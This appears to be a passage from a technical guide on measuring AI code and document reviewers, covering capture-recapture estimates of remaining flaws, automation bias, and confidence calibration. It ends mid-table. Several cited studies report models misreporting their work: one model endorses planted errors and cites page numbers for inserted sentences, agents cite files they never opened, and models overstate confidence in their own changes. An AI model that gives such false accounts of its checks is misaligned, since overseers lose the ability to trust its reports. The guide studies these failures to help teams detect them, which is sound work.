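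Clearer specifications might help with the rest. Dong had a model add a missing rule to the specifications of 32 unflagged programs, and reviewers then correctly described the failure in nine. All nine were among the few programs where the new rule didn't contradict the hidden tests. They came from only five problems, so the gain could be chance. But if several reviewers pass work with vague requirements, asking the owner what the work should do may be more useful than another review.

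### Deciding whether to run another pass

Another pass is worth running if the harm from the flaws it should catch outweighs the expense of the pass and the time spent checking its findings. You can estimate its yield by running the same reviewer K times on a set of typical items, confirming which findings are real, and then counting the real flaws that exactly one pass found (s) and the false alarms that exactly one pass raised (a).

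Each of the s flaws had a one in K chance of turning up in the last pass, so on average the last pass added s/K new flaws. The next pass should add no more than that, because the same reviewer tends to find the easier flaws first. False alarms follow the same arithmetic. If a pass costs C, checking a finding costs I, and a missed flaw costs H on average, the team should run another pass when

(s/K) × H > C + [(s + a)/K] × I

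In Dong's study, the eighth reading by GPT-5.6 Terra raised recall by 1.9 points and false alarms by about 1.1 points. In a set of 1,000 programs, 100 of them flawed, that reading would catch about two more flawed programs and flag about ten more correct ones. If a reading costs 10 cents per program and checking a flagged program costs $25, the eighth reading and the extra checks cost about $400, or $205 per flaw caught. That is worth paying for code that handles payments, but not for a script that someone will run once. If only 10 of the 1,000 programs were flawed, the cost would be about $1,950 per flaw.

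The Pillow scans cost about $161 each. At that price, the second scan cost $5 per new location, and an eleventh would cost at least $29 per new location. These figures exclude the cost of checking whether the locations were vulnerable.

One document rarely has enough flaws to give a useful value of s. It is better to combine the counts from many items, choose a number of passes for each type of work, and repeat the calculation when the model or prompt changes. The result shows only whether another pass is worth running, and estimating how many flaws remain is a separate problem.

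A different reviewer might find flaws that the current one never will, and the count s doesn't measure this either. To test one, the team can run it on the known flaws that every earlier pass missed and on the sound items that every earlier pass cleared. The team then scales the new catches and false alarms to its real prevalence and uses them in place of s/K and a/K in the formula. It can compare a new instruction, a different tool and another model in the same way, and choose whichever catches the next flaw at the lowest cost.

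## Estimating how many flaws remain

Recall on a test set shows how much a reviewer misses on average, but a lawyer about to approve a contract needs to know how many flaws that contract still has. There are three ways to estimate this: planting flaws in the document, comparing two reviewers' lists, and counting the findings that turned up only once. All of them extrapolate from flaws that someone found, so they go wrong when the remaining flaws are harder to find.

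### Planting flaws in the document itself

Suppose a team plants 10 flaws in a contract, and the reviewer finds 8 of them along with 20 real ones. If the reviewer also caught 80% of the real flaws, the contract had 20 / 0.8 = 25 real flaws, and 5 remain. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces this method to Mills, who proposed it for software testing in 1972.

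Ten planted flaws give only a rough estimate. Finding 8 of 10 is consistent with a recall between 49% and 94%, which would mean 21 to 41 real flaws. Finding 80 of 100 would narrow the range to 23 to 28, but few contracts have room for 100 planted flaws. Planting many could also change the reviewer's recall, which mostly fell as Pushkar and colleagues planted more flaws per file.

The method also requires planted and real flaws to be equally hard to find. Musa and colleagues objected in 1984 that planted defects are much easier to find. If the reviewer catches 80% of the planted flaws but only 40% of the real ones, the 20 real flaws it found are out of 50, so 30 remain instead of the 5 that the method estimates.

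If the reviewer finds 8 of the 10 planted flaws and no real ones, the formula gives an estimate of zero real flaws, which is too optimistic. With a recall of 80%, the reviewer would miss a single real flaw 20% of the time, but it would miss all three of three real flaws only 0.8% of the time if the misses are independent. The result is therefore good evidence against several real flaws about as hard to find as the planted ones, but weak evidence against a single one.

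### Comparing two reviewers

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals in a first catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second. This method, called capture-recapture, can also be used on the findings of two reviewers who search the same document separately.

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 real flaws, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists.

| | B found it | B missed it |
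|---|---|---|
| A found it | 6 | 6 |
| A missed it | 4 | unknown |

B found half of the flaws that A found. If B also found half of the flaws that A missed, then its 10 findings are half of all the flaws, and the total is 20. The two lists have 16 different flaws between them, so both reviewers would have missed 4.

In general, if A finds a flaws, B finds b, and m are on both lists, B's recall is about m/a. Dividing b by that recall gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total:

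N = ab / m

This assumes that B is equally likely to catch a flaw whether or not A caught it.

When the overlap is small, the estimate is unstable and tends to be too high. With 3 shared findings instead of 6, it would be 40, and with 2 it would be 60. Chapman's correction reduces the bias:

N = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

With this correction, the estimates for overlaps of 6, 3 and 2 are 19.4, 34.8 and 46.7. In an example with frogs from *The Undiscovered*, by the security researcher Geer (2015), the correction lowers an estimate from 424 to 377. Geer suggests estimating how many vulnerabilities a program has by comparing three or more independent attempts to break into it.

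An approximate standard error for Chapman's estimate is

standard error = √[(a + 1)(b + 1)(a − m)(b − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))]

In the example with 6 shared findings, the standard error is 3.0, so the 95% interval runs from about 14 to 25 flaws. Since the reviewers have already found 16, between zero and nine remain.

The team has to remove false alarms before doing the calculation. A false alarm that only one reviewer raises makes that reviewer's list longer without adding to the overlap. If A and B each added five of these, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would rise from 20 to 43.

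Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, give the size of this error for a special case. They were counting the places where a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses its own definitions, and they had a complete index to compare with. A simple text search, with 82% of its matches correct, gave an estimate 1.22 times the true number, and a better search, with 87% correct, gave 1.14 times. They point out that when one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true number divided by the share of correct entries in the other list.

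Unnoticed duplicates cause a similar error. If two reviewers describe the same flaw differently and nobody notices, the overlap looks too small and the estimate is too high. In the experiments that Briand and colleagues analyzed, two people merged the inspectors' lists before the number of flaws was estimated.

### How accurate the estimates were in software inspection

Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs introduced capture-recapture to software inspection in 1992. They applied it to 13 reviews of requirements and designs, in which several inspectors had searched separately before meeting. The inspectors found the estimates plausible, but nobody knew the true number of defects.

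Later experiments used documents with known errors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had people look for spelling and grammar mistakes, and the standard estimates of the total were too low. They then separated the errors that many readers had found from those that few had found. One way of doing this still underestimated the total, and another overestimated it.

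Briand and colleagues used data from software professionals at NASA, who had inspected requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight people had read each document, so the researchers could form many teams of two to six and compare each team's estimate with the actual number of defects.

The estimates were generally too low. The researchers' standard was a typical error of at most 20% and no extreme results, and no method met it with fewer than four inspectors. With three inspectors, the best method's estimates were typically 27% too low, and another method once gave an estimate fifteen times the true number.

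For four or more inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Its simplest version adds to the number of different flaws found, D, most of the number that only one reviewer found, s. With k reviewers,

N = D + s(k − 1) / k

If five reviewers find 20 different flaws, 5 of which only one of them found, the estimate is 24.

Two reviewers may still be enough to decide whether to inspect a document again. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated 48 situations with different mixes of defects and inspectors. Chapman's estimate led to the right decision most often and did better than never reinspecting. Deciding whether to reinspect requires less accuracy than counting the remaining flaws, since estimates of 8 and 12 may lead to the same choice.

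There is little evidence on how well the method works in everyday use. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004, often cited under the name Petersson) reviewed the method's first ten years and found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that the field needed more experience from practice. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) used the method to predict the total number of bugs when many outside testers send in reports.

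### Findings that turn up only once

Before a release, the number of remaining defects may matter less than how likely users are to encounter one. Ten defects in a rarely used menu can affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, use reports from test users to estimate the chance that the next report is about an undiscovered defect. If there are n reports and s defects were reported exactly once, the estimate is s/n. With 200 reports and 6 defects reported once, it is 3%.

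The reason is that a report picked at random from the 200 has a 3% chance of being the only report of its defect. Such a report would have revealed a new defect if it had come last, so the next report should have about the same chance of revealing one, or slightly less.

The ratio is an upper bound only on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 reports, s/n averaged 29.3% and the true chance 27.7%, but s/n was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of the simulated samples. After 100 reports, that share rose to 89%. A team that needs a reliable limit for one release should add a safety margin.

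The reports must also come from people using the software. A bug tracker that merges duplicate reports is unsuitable, because every bug would seem to have been reported only once.

When the counts come from repeated AI reviews, the ratio instead estimates the chance that another finding from the same reviewer would be new. Snyk reports that of 161 findings that matched nothing in its answer key, 80 appeared in only one of five identical runs and 22 appeared in all five. The other 59 appeared in two to four runs, so the 161 findings were reported between 308 and 426 times in total, and s/n is between 19% and 26%. Another run would probably produce more new findings, real or false. A ratio of zero, like a flat recall curve, would be no evidence against flaws that the model never reports.

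### Why hard flaws disappear from the estimate

Suppose a document has 100 flaws, of which 40 are easy to catch and 60 are hard. A reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each easy flaw and a 2% chance of catching each hard one. The table shows the average result of two independent reviews.

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the document | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Found by each review | 36 | 1.2 | 37.2 |
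| Found by both | 32.4 | 0.02 | 32.4 |
| Found by at least one | 39.6 | 2.4 | 42 |
| Still there | 0.4 | 57.6 | 58 |

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 37.2² / 32.4, or about 43 flaws, but the true number is 58. The reviews have found 42, so the estimate implies that only about one remains. Chapman's correction makes almost no difference, and its 95% interval goes up only to about 45. The interval accounts for chance but not for the possibility that some flaws are much harder to find than others.

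The two lists can't reveal this, because a document with 43 flaws, each with an 87% chance of being caught, would give the same counts.

In 1993, Vander Wiel and Votta suggested sorting flaws into groups of similar difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group. Geer explains that this works only if each group includes some flaws that more than one reviewer found. In the example, there is about a 98% chance that the two reviews share no hard flaws.

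More reviews help only a little. Five reviews would find about 46 flaws on average, and the jackknife would estimate a total of 50, implying that 4 remain when the true number is 54. The five or six flaws found only once would be a sign that the reviews had missed others, but they wouldn't show how many. If there were 600 hard flaws, each with a 0.2% chance of being caught in any one review, about six would be found once and 594 would remain.

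Similar models make the problem worse because they tend to find and miss the same flaws, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. In the extreme case, two runs list the same 20 flaws. The estimate is then 20 × 20 / 20 = 20, so no flaws seem to remain.

Even partial similarity between reviewers can make the estimate too low. In the earlier example, two reviewers each miss 40% of flaws, with misses as correlated as the errors Kohli measured. Out of 100 flaws, they would find 75 between them, with about 45 of them found by both, so the estimated total would be 79. Only about 5 flaws would seem to remain, when the true number is 25.

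*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) shows how often good reviewers miss the same flaws. It tested coding agents on 265 changes, each of which had introduced a known vulnerability. Three of the best agents found 207, 198 and 196. If their misses had been independent, about 4 vulnerabilities would have escaped all three. In fact, 23 escaped every agent tested, a group that included these three and several others.

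Reviewers with different specialties cause the opposite error. If one looks for security flaws and another for accounting mistakes, their lists will barely overlap, even if few flaws remain. The estimate will then be too high for the kinds of flaw they cover, though it will still leave out kinds that neither looks for.

### Attempts on the output of AI systems

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) describes two attempts to apply capture-recapture to the findings or judgements of language models. In a preprint called VSAT, Hirashima estimates how complete a security audit of a web application is. The audit examines the application through several "lenses", and the method treats each lens as a separate reviewer. If the lenses focus on different kinds of flaw, their findings will overlap little, so the estimated total number of flaws could be too high.

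Kansal used the method on several models judging whether the labels in a dataset were wrong. The intervals for the number of wrong labels were valid, but so wide that the estimate was no more useful than a simple count.

Theodoro's own study estimates how many actions an AI agent took that none of its logs recorded. The logs correspond to reviewers and the actions to flaws. A separate ledger recorded every action, so Theodoro could check how often the 95% intervals contained the true number. The table shows the results for different ways of deleting log entries and gives a comparable reviewing problem for each.

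| Problem with the logs | Intervals containing the true number | Comparable problem in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None: entries lost one at a time and matched exactly | 95% | – |
| Entries matched by what they described, without an exact ID | 89% in one setting, 40% in another | Treating similar comments as the same flaw |
| Many actions hidden inside one log entry | 76% | Flaws in files that no reviewer opens |
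| Entries lost in blocks of 12 | 56% | Several reviewers skipping the same section |
| A fifth more loss among actions that one of the logs couldn't show | 19% | Flaws that are hard for every reviewer |

Nothing in the output gave these failures away. In the last row, the intervals were barely wider than when the method worked.

The method did work in a live test where the log-forwarding components crashed and restarted. The intervals contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, most of which seem to have come from the laptop sleeping or running low on battery. Counting all 23 as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.

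That success depended on the third log, which recorded what had changed by the end. The other two recorded the agent's actions as they happened, and the same crash could interrupt both. Without the third log, the intervals contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

For the same reason, a team should compare an AI review with a different kind of check, such as human review or testing, rather than a second run of the same model. This reduces shared misses but doesn't eliminate them, because some flaws are hard for both people and models to find.

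### When to report an estimate

A capture-recapture estimate can serve as a rough lower bound on the total number of flaws if these conditions hold:

- Someone has confirmed every finding and merged the duplicates.
- The reviewers searched the whole document separately, with the same broad instructions.
- The overlap is large enough to give a useful interval.

Under these conditions, differences in difficulty and shared blind spots both lower the estimate, so the true number is probably higher. Chance can still raise the estimate, so the team should report the lower end of the interval. In the earlier example with lists of 12 and 10, the lower end was 14 flaws, fewer than the 16 already found, so the result doesn't establish that any remain. If the counts were five times as large, with lists of 60 and 50 and an overlap of 30, the reviewers would have found 80 flaws and the lower end would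 be 84. The team could then report that at least four more probably remain.

The estimate should never serve as an upper bound or support a claim such as "this review is 95% complete". A high estimate is a good reason to look again, but reviewers should not stop because of a low one. Scaling up a low estimate does not reliably correct it. Briand and colleagues tried correcting estimates by the average error in earlier inspections and confirmed with their data that the approach has limits.

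A team should not report an estimate if the lists come from repeated runs of one model, if the reviewers had different specialties, or if nobody has checked the findings. It also should not report one if both reviews are clean, because the Lincoln-Petersen formula then divides zero by zero, and Chapman's correction gives a total of zero flaws, however poor the reviewers are. In that case, recall measured on known flaws is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on finding anything in the document under review.

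## How people respond to a clean review

A person who checks the work after an AI reviewer can catch what it missed, but only by searching for it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. A person with this bias may accept a clean verdict, check only the places the AI flagged, or skip the human review altogether.

### How much the person adds

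Suppose an AI reviewer and a person each miss 30% of flaws. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 9% of flaws (0.3 × 0.3). If the person searches only where the AI pointed, they find nothing new, and the pair still misses 30%.

The joint miss rate is the AI's miss rate multiplied by the share of its misses that the person also misses. The table shows this for two AI reviewers. The second misses 67% of flaws, as do the best systems in *CR-Bench-v2*. The calculation assumes that the person accepts every correct finding.

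| Share of the AI's misses that the person also misses | Joint miss rate, AI misses 30% | Joint miss rate, AI misses 67% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 20% |
| 45% | 14% | 30% |
| 70% | 21% | 47% |
| 100% | 30% | 67% |

This person would miss 30% of problems when working alone, so the weaker AI does harm if the person overlooks more than about 45% of the problems the AI missed.

A high joint miss rate doesn't prove that people relied on the AI, because some flaws are hard for both to find. If their misses had a correlation of 0.39, the figure Kohli found for errors between models, the joint miss rate in the first example would be 17% even if the person never saw the AI review. To measure reliance, an experiment has to compare how people perform with and without the AI review.

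### Accepting a clean verdict

The closest match to a clean review is in *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024). In four experiments, 152 people without medical training each searched 300 mammograms, 10% of which had a cancer. A computer message was right for two-thirds of the images. In two experiments, the message appeared only when the computer suspected a cancer. In the other two, every image without a suspected cancer also carried a message, either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

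Participants missed more cancers when every image had a message, and raised about as many false alarms. A "nothing here" message therefore seems to do more harm than no message. But different people took part in each experiment, and nobody searched without the system, so the study didn't measure how well they would have done unaided.

People with more expertise rely less on AI suggestions, but they still rely on them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

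| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The results cover wrong ratings in general, so they don't isolate the effect of a false all-clear. The opening run of correct suggestions resembles a team trying a new tool on easy work and learning to trust it.

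A missed flaw is also harder to check than a false alarm. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses legal drafting, notes that a lawyer can look up an invented citation, but nothing in a document points to an authority that the AI left out. The lawyer has to redo the research to find it. A clean review has the same problem because it gives the reader no claim to verify.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked patient messages drafted by AI and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. They missed omissions about as often as false statements.

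### Looking only where the AI pointed

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 developers, who wrote 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. The researchers planted 48 issues in the programs, including logic bugs, duplicated code and misleading documentation. Developers started with no review, a review written by GPT-4, or a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers falsely described this last kind of review as automatic.

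| Starting point | Planted issues in the starting review | Planted issues in the final review (median) | Different lines that developers commented on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 50% | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 42% on average | 50% | 371 |
| Complete review | 100% | 100% | 407 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review found no more of the planted issues than those who worked alone. They reported more issues overall, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They kept 89% of GPT-4's findings on average and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned, while developers working alone commented on more varied parts of the code.

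If the developers had found half of the issues independently of GPT-4, the two together would have found about 71%, but they actually found about 50%. Some of that gap may come from issues that were hard for both to find, and the calculation mixes an average with a median. The experiment was also small, and its 95% interval for the effect of GPT-4's review includes both a halving and a doubling of the odds of finding a planted issue.

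Neither kind of AI review saved time or made developers more confident. The complete review also took time to check, although its comments on the planted issues were all correct. Developers who started from GPT-4's review found few of the planted issues it had missed. A stronger model would therefore improve the result, but developers would probably still not find most of the issues it missed.

Evidence from everyday use is less direct. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many AI comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average. Neither result measures how many bugs the developers missed.

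### Skipping the human review

If nobody reads the work after a clean AI review, the joint miss rate equals the AI's. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) concludes that fully automated review would be unreliable, and proposes that a model review every change while one person decides which changes need human review. If that person relies on the AI's findings to decide, changes with flaws the AI missed are the most likely to go unread. It is safer to decide based on how much damage a change could do, which is what Vercel tried to do.

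Breast screening shows what evidence a team would need before removing a human reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's AI with the first of two human readers on 115,973 mammograms. Counting cancers found during 39 months of follow-up, the AI caught 54.1% and the first reader 43.7%, with similar false alarm rates. In a simulation where the AI replaced the second reader but a person still read every image, reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. A software team would have to compare its AI with its own reviewers in the same way, using flaws that neither helped find.

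Skipping reviews may also make people worse at them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) uses practitioners' writing about code review to build a theory that less practice and shallower reading weaken later reviews. The theory is based on opinions, and practitioners disagree about whether automation makes code better or worse.

### When people and AI find more together

People can find more with AI despite automation bias. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women and 119 radiologists in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. They called back about the same share of women for further tests in both groups. But the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed.

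A smaller study had the opposite result. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of images with an unusually high share of cancers. AI support lowered the share of cancers they caught by 7%, but it also reduced false alarms and cut the average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds. People can catch more of what an AI flags and miss more of what it doesn't, so the net effect depends on the AI's recall and on how much less carefully people search when they use it.

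Having people and AI read scans separately makes it easier to see what each contributes. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency head scans, with 176 confirmed brain bleeds. The algorithms flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist found 16 of those, leaving 8 that only the AI caught. The study confirmed bleeds only among scans that a person or an algorithm had flagged, so its total excludes any bleeds that every reader and algorithm missed.

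People sometimes overrule an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high after a wrong AI opinion as after a wrong human one. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a majority of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances and was right in 76, including 52 where the AI had missed something. That count leaves out the AI errors that most of them accepted, so it doesn't show how often they rejected a wrong all-clear.

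#### Trials with legal documents

There is little evidence on how lawyers review contracts when they have an AI's findings. Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* describes an early test in which 20 lawyers and a program from LawGeex reviewed the same five confidentiality agreements. The lawyers averaged 85% accuracy and the program 94%, but nobody tested them together. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave law students GPT-4 for legal analysis. The students worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

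The closest trial concerns default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant doesn't respond. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 100 debt cases that a California court had approved after human review. They found 37 that needed amendment before approval and four that the court should have refused.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), 66 law students checked debt cases against seven legal requirements, with or without an AI assistant. The assistant marked each requirement as satisfied or not and quoted the evidence from the file. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time.

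The published recall for each requirement implies that students without the assistant missed 22 of 89 defects (25%), and students with it missed 14 (16%). Six of the eight additional defects caught with the assistant concerned one requirement, that the creditor's request not exceed the one in the original complaint. The time limit may also have made the assistant look more helpful, because the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. Students sometimes followed the assistant's mistakes but caught most of them.

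The quotations may have helped, since they gave students something to check even when the assistant found no problem. The trial didn't include an assistant without quotations, so it can't isolate their effect. A contract reviewer could likewise quote the clause that satisfies each requirement.

### Which remedies work

Reading before seeing the AI review has the best evidence, but mainly for reviews that flag the wrong place. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) had 20 untrained people search mammograms, 10% of which had a cancer. They missed 29% of the cancers when the computer's marks appeared from the start and 21% when they searched first. False alarms didn't change reliably.

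Most of the gain from searching first came from images where the computer had marked the wrong place. The order made no reliable difference for cancers the computer had left unmarked, which correspond to a clean review. When the mark was right, searching first raised misses from 6% to 11%, perhaps because people stuck to their first answer. Kunar also cites eye-tracking evidence that people search less of an image on their first look if they know the computer will check it afterwards.

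Making the AI optional isn't a good substitute. In another experiment, Kunar let people decide after each search whether to see the marks, and they looked only 34% of the time. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a similar option for code, an assistant that developers can question as they review. A team that offers such an assistant should count how often people use it.

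Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the developer has submitted comments. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, added an AI to breast screening as an extra reader after the usual two people. It could find 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. This order keeps the AI from influencing where people look, but they still have to do a full review.

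**Leaving out the all-clear.** Patterson and Kunar recommend showing messages only for suspected cancers. A code review tool could likewise post a message only when it finds a problem, but it would still have to record whether the review finished.

The evidence for showing people which parts the AI did not examine is indirect. Developers look where a review points, so a list of unopened files might draw them there. An agent's log can supply that list, though the agent may have opened a file without checking it properly. If a model has received the whole document, a list of checks it didn't make, such as comparing citations with their sources, is more useful. People might then check less carefully anything that isn't on the list. The team can test this by planting flaws in both listed and unlisted parts and comparing the share people find with and without the list.

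Warnings alone have done little to prevent misses. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes three experiments with 40 people each. A mild warning that the computer's marks could cause misses had no effect. A strong warning to ignore the marks reduced misses only when the computer had marked the wrong place and half the images had a cancer. When 10% had a cancer, it reduced false alarms but not misses. It never helped people find unmarked cancers. These were verbal warnings, so stating a measured miss rate could work differently. The rate is probably more useful for deciding which work needs a full human review than as a notice beside each result.

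In the research on rare targets, planting extra targets to keep human searchers attentive had mixed results. Planted flaws are more dependable for measuring how a clean review affects what reviewers miss. A team can take flaws that its AI missed in testing, put them in ordinary-looking changes, and show the AI's clean review to only half of the reviewers. If the clean review raises the miss rate from 30% to 45%, about 160 reviews in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Someone has to keep a list of the planted flaws and remove them before the changes are merged.

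## Writing a completeness claim and auditing it

A completeness claim is a statement about what share of the problems in a piece of work a review has found. The shortest and most common one is "no further issues". A useful claim also includes what the reviewer examined and how often similar claims have turned out to be wrong. To measure that error rate, someone has to examine a sample of the work the reviewer passed as clean.

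### Why a model's own all-clear is weak evidence

*Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet could check research data. A person had copied details from ten documents on health and town planning into a table. The researchers put deliberate errors into the table and told the model to compare it carefully with the documents. The model detected 2 of 39 errors.

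The model also marked many wrong entries as correct, including nine of ten false publication dates. When the researchers swapped the contents of columns and rows, it marked the misplaced entries as correct and cited page numbers for them. It also gave page numbers for two random sentences the researchers had inserted. It had marked the unaltered table as accurate too, so its approval carried almost no information about whether the table was right.

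This test was small and used a model from 2024, and newer models would probably catch more. But the result is a good reason not to treat a page number as proof that a model checked the page. A quotation is safer, because a short program can confirm that the quoted words are in the document.

Agents can also cite files they never opened. Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, gave AI agents 1,251 legal tasks, with a median of seven source files each. In transcripts of GPT-5.5 working in OpenAI's Codex, the agent cited spreadsheets without opening them, though Geng and Liu don't report how often. A team can catch this by comparing the files an agent cites with the files opened in its log.

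An agent can open every file and still miss something important. In one of Geng and Liu's examples, the agent had all 28 documents for a data protection memo but analyzed the wrong decision. Overall, GPT-5.5 met 79.8% of the grading criteria but met every criterion in only 3.8% of tasks. When Geng and Liu added task-specific instructions and checks on sources, numbers and dates, those figures rose to 89.9% and 11.0%, so the improved agent still left something out or got something wrong in 89% of tasks.

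### Calibrating stated confidence

Some reviewers attach a probability to their verdicts. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

Models often greatly overestimate the chance that their own work is correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then had each model review its own changes and estimate the chance that each was correct. The last column of the table shows how often a correct change got a higher estimate than an incorrect one. Guessing would score 50%.

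| Model | Average stated chance of being correct | Actually correct | Correct change rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate cut the share of failed changes that got a confidence of at least 70% from 72% to 45%, but raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents. GPT-5.2 Codex, however, lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad changes, so they were no more useful for distinguishing the two.

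A team can correct overconfidence by replacing the stated probabilities with observed ones, but this doesn't make the reviewer any better at spotting bad work. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), recalibrating one model's confidence cut its Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, from 0.459 to 0.248. Yet the corrected probabilities were only about 0.1% better than giving every program the same average probability. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), however, found other agents' stated confidence useful for ranking cases, though too high to read as a probability.

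To calibrate a reviewer's clean reviews, a team can follow these steps:

1. At the end of every review, ask for the probability that no flaw of the listed kinds remains, and save the answer.
2. Sort past clean reviews into a few bands by stated probability.
3. Have experts examine a random sample from each band.
4. Report the share of sound work in the band in place of the model's number.

Suppose a team does this with 1,000 clean reviews.

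| Stated probability | Average stated | Clean reviews | Examined | Flawed | Actually sound (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 98% | 600 | 200 | 16 | 92% (87–95%) |
| 80–94% | 88% | 300 | 200 | 24 | 88% (83–92%) |
| Under 80% | 65% | 100 | 100 | 20 | 80% (71–87%) |

When this reviewer is most confident, 8% of its clean reviews are wrong, four times the 2% its stated probabilities imply. Its confidence is still useful, because work in the bottom confidence band is more than twice as likely to be flawed as work in the top band. If all three bands had the same share of sound work, the team could ignore the stated probabilities.

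Step 3 takes the most effort, but the shortcut of counting only the flaws that users happen to report makes every band look better than it is. Recent reviews look best of all, because their flaws have had the least time to surface. A team that can't afford expert checks should at least count the flaws reported within a fixed period after each review, such as six months, and treat the result as a minimum.

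### What conformal methods guarantee

A model can also estimate what share of the flaws it has found. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar skill by giving six models some of the passages from a Wikipedia article or a survey paper and asking what share of the whole they had. Four of the six did worse than always guessing the average share. All six tended to guess too high when they had almost none of the passages, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often called a set nearly complete when most of it was missing.

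Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to set a margin around its next estimate. The resulting intervals contained the true share about 90% of the time, as intended, but were very wide. On the Wikipedia articles, the best model's margin was about 38 percentage points either way, so an estimate of 60% came with an interval from 22% to 98%. The worst model's margin was 74 points. These are mostly small or older models, and stronger ones might have smaller margins.

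Only the lower limit matters for a completeness claim. Suppose a team has 99 past reviews of documents whose flaws are all known. For each review, the team subtracts the share of flaws the model found from the share claimed. It sorts the 99 differences from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. Suppose that difference is 40 percentage points. If the model's next claim is 95%, the team subtracts 40 points and reports that the model found "at least 55%" of the flaws. In the long run, at least 90% of such statements will be true.

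That guarantee holds only if new reviews resemble the 99 old ones, with the same model, prompt and mix of work. The answer key must also be complete, since unknown flaws would make past reviews look more thorough than they were. The 90% is an average over all documents. If three-quarters of a firm's contracts are short, the statements could be true for every short contract but only 60% of long ones. A firm that cares about long contracts should calibrate on them separately.

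### A template for the claim

The table below has a template for a completeness claim, filled in for two imaginary reviews. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Part of the claim | Code change | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | The six changed files and five files that use them | All 38 pages and Schedules 1–3, in one pass |
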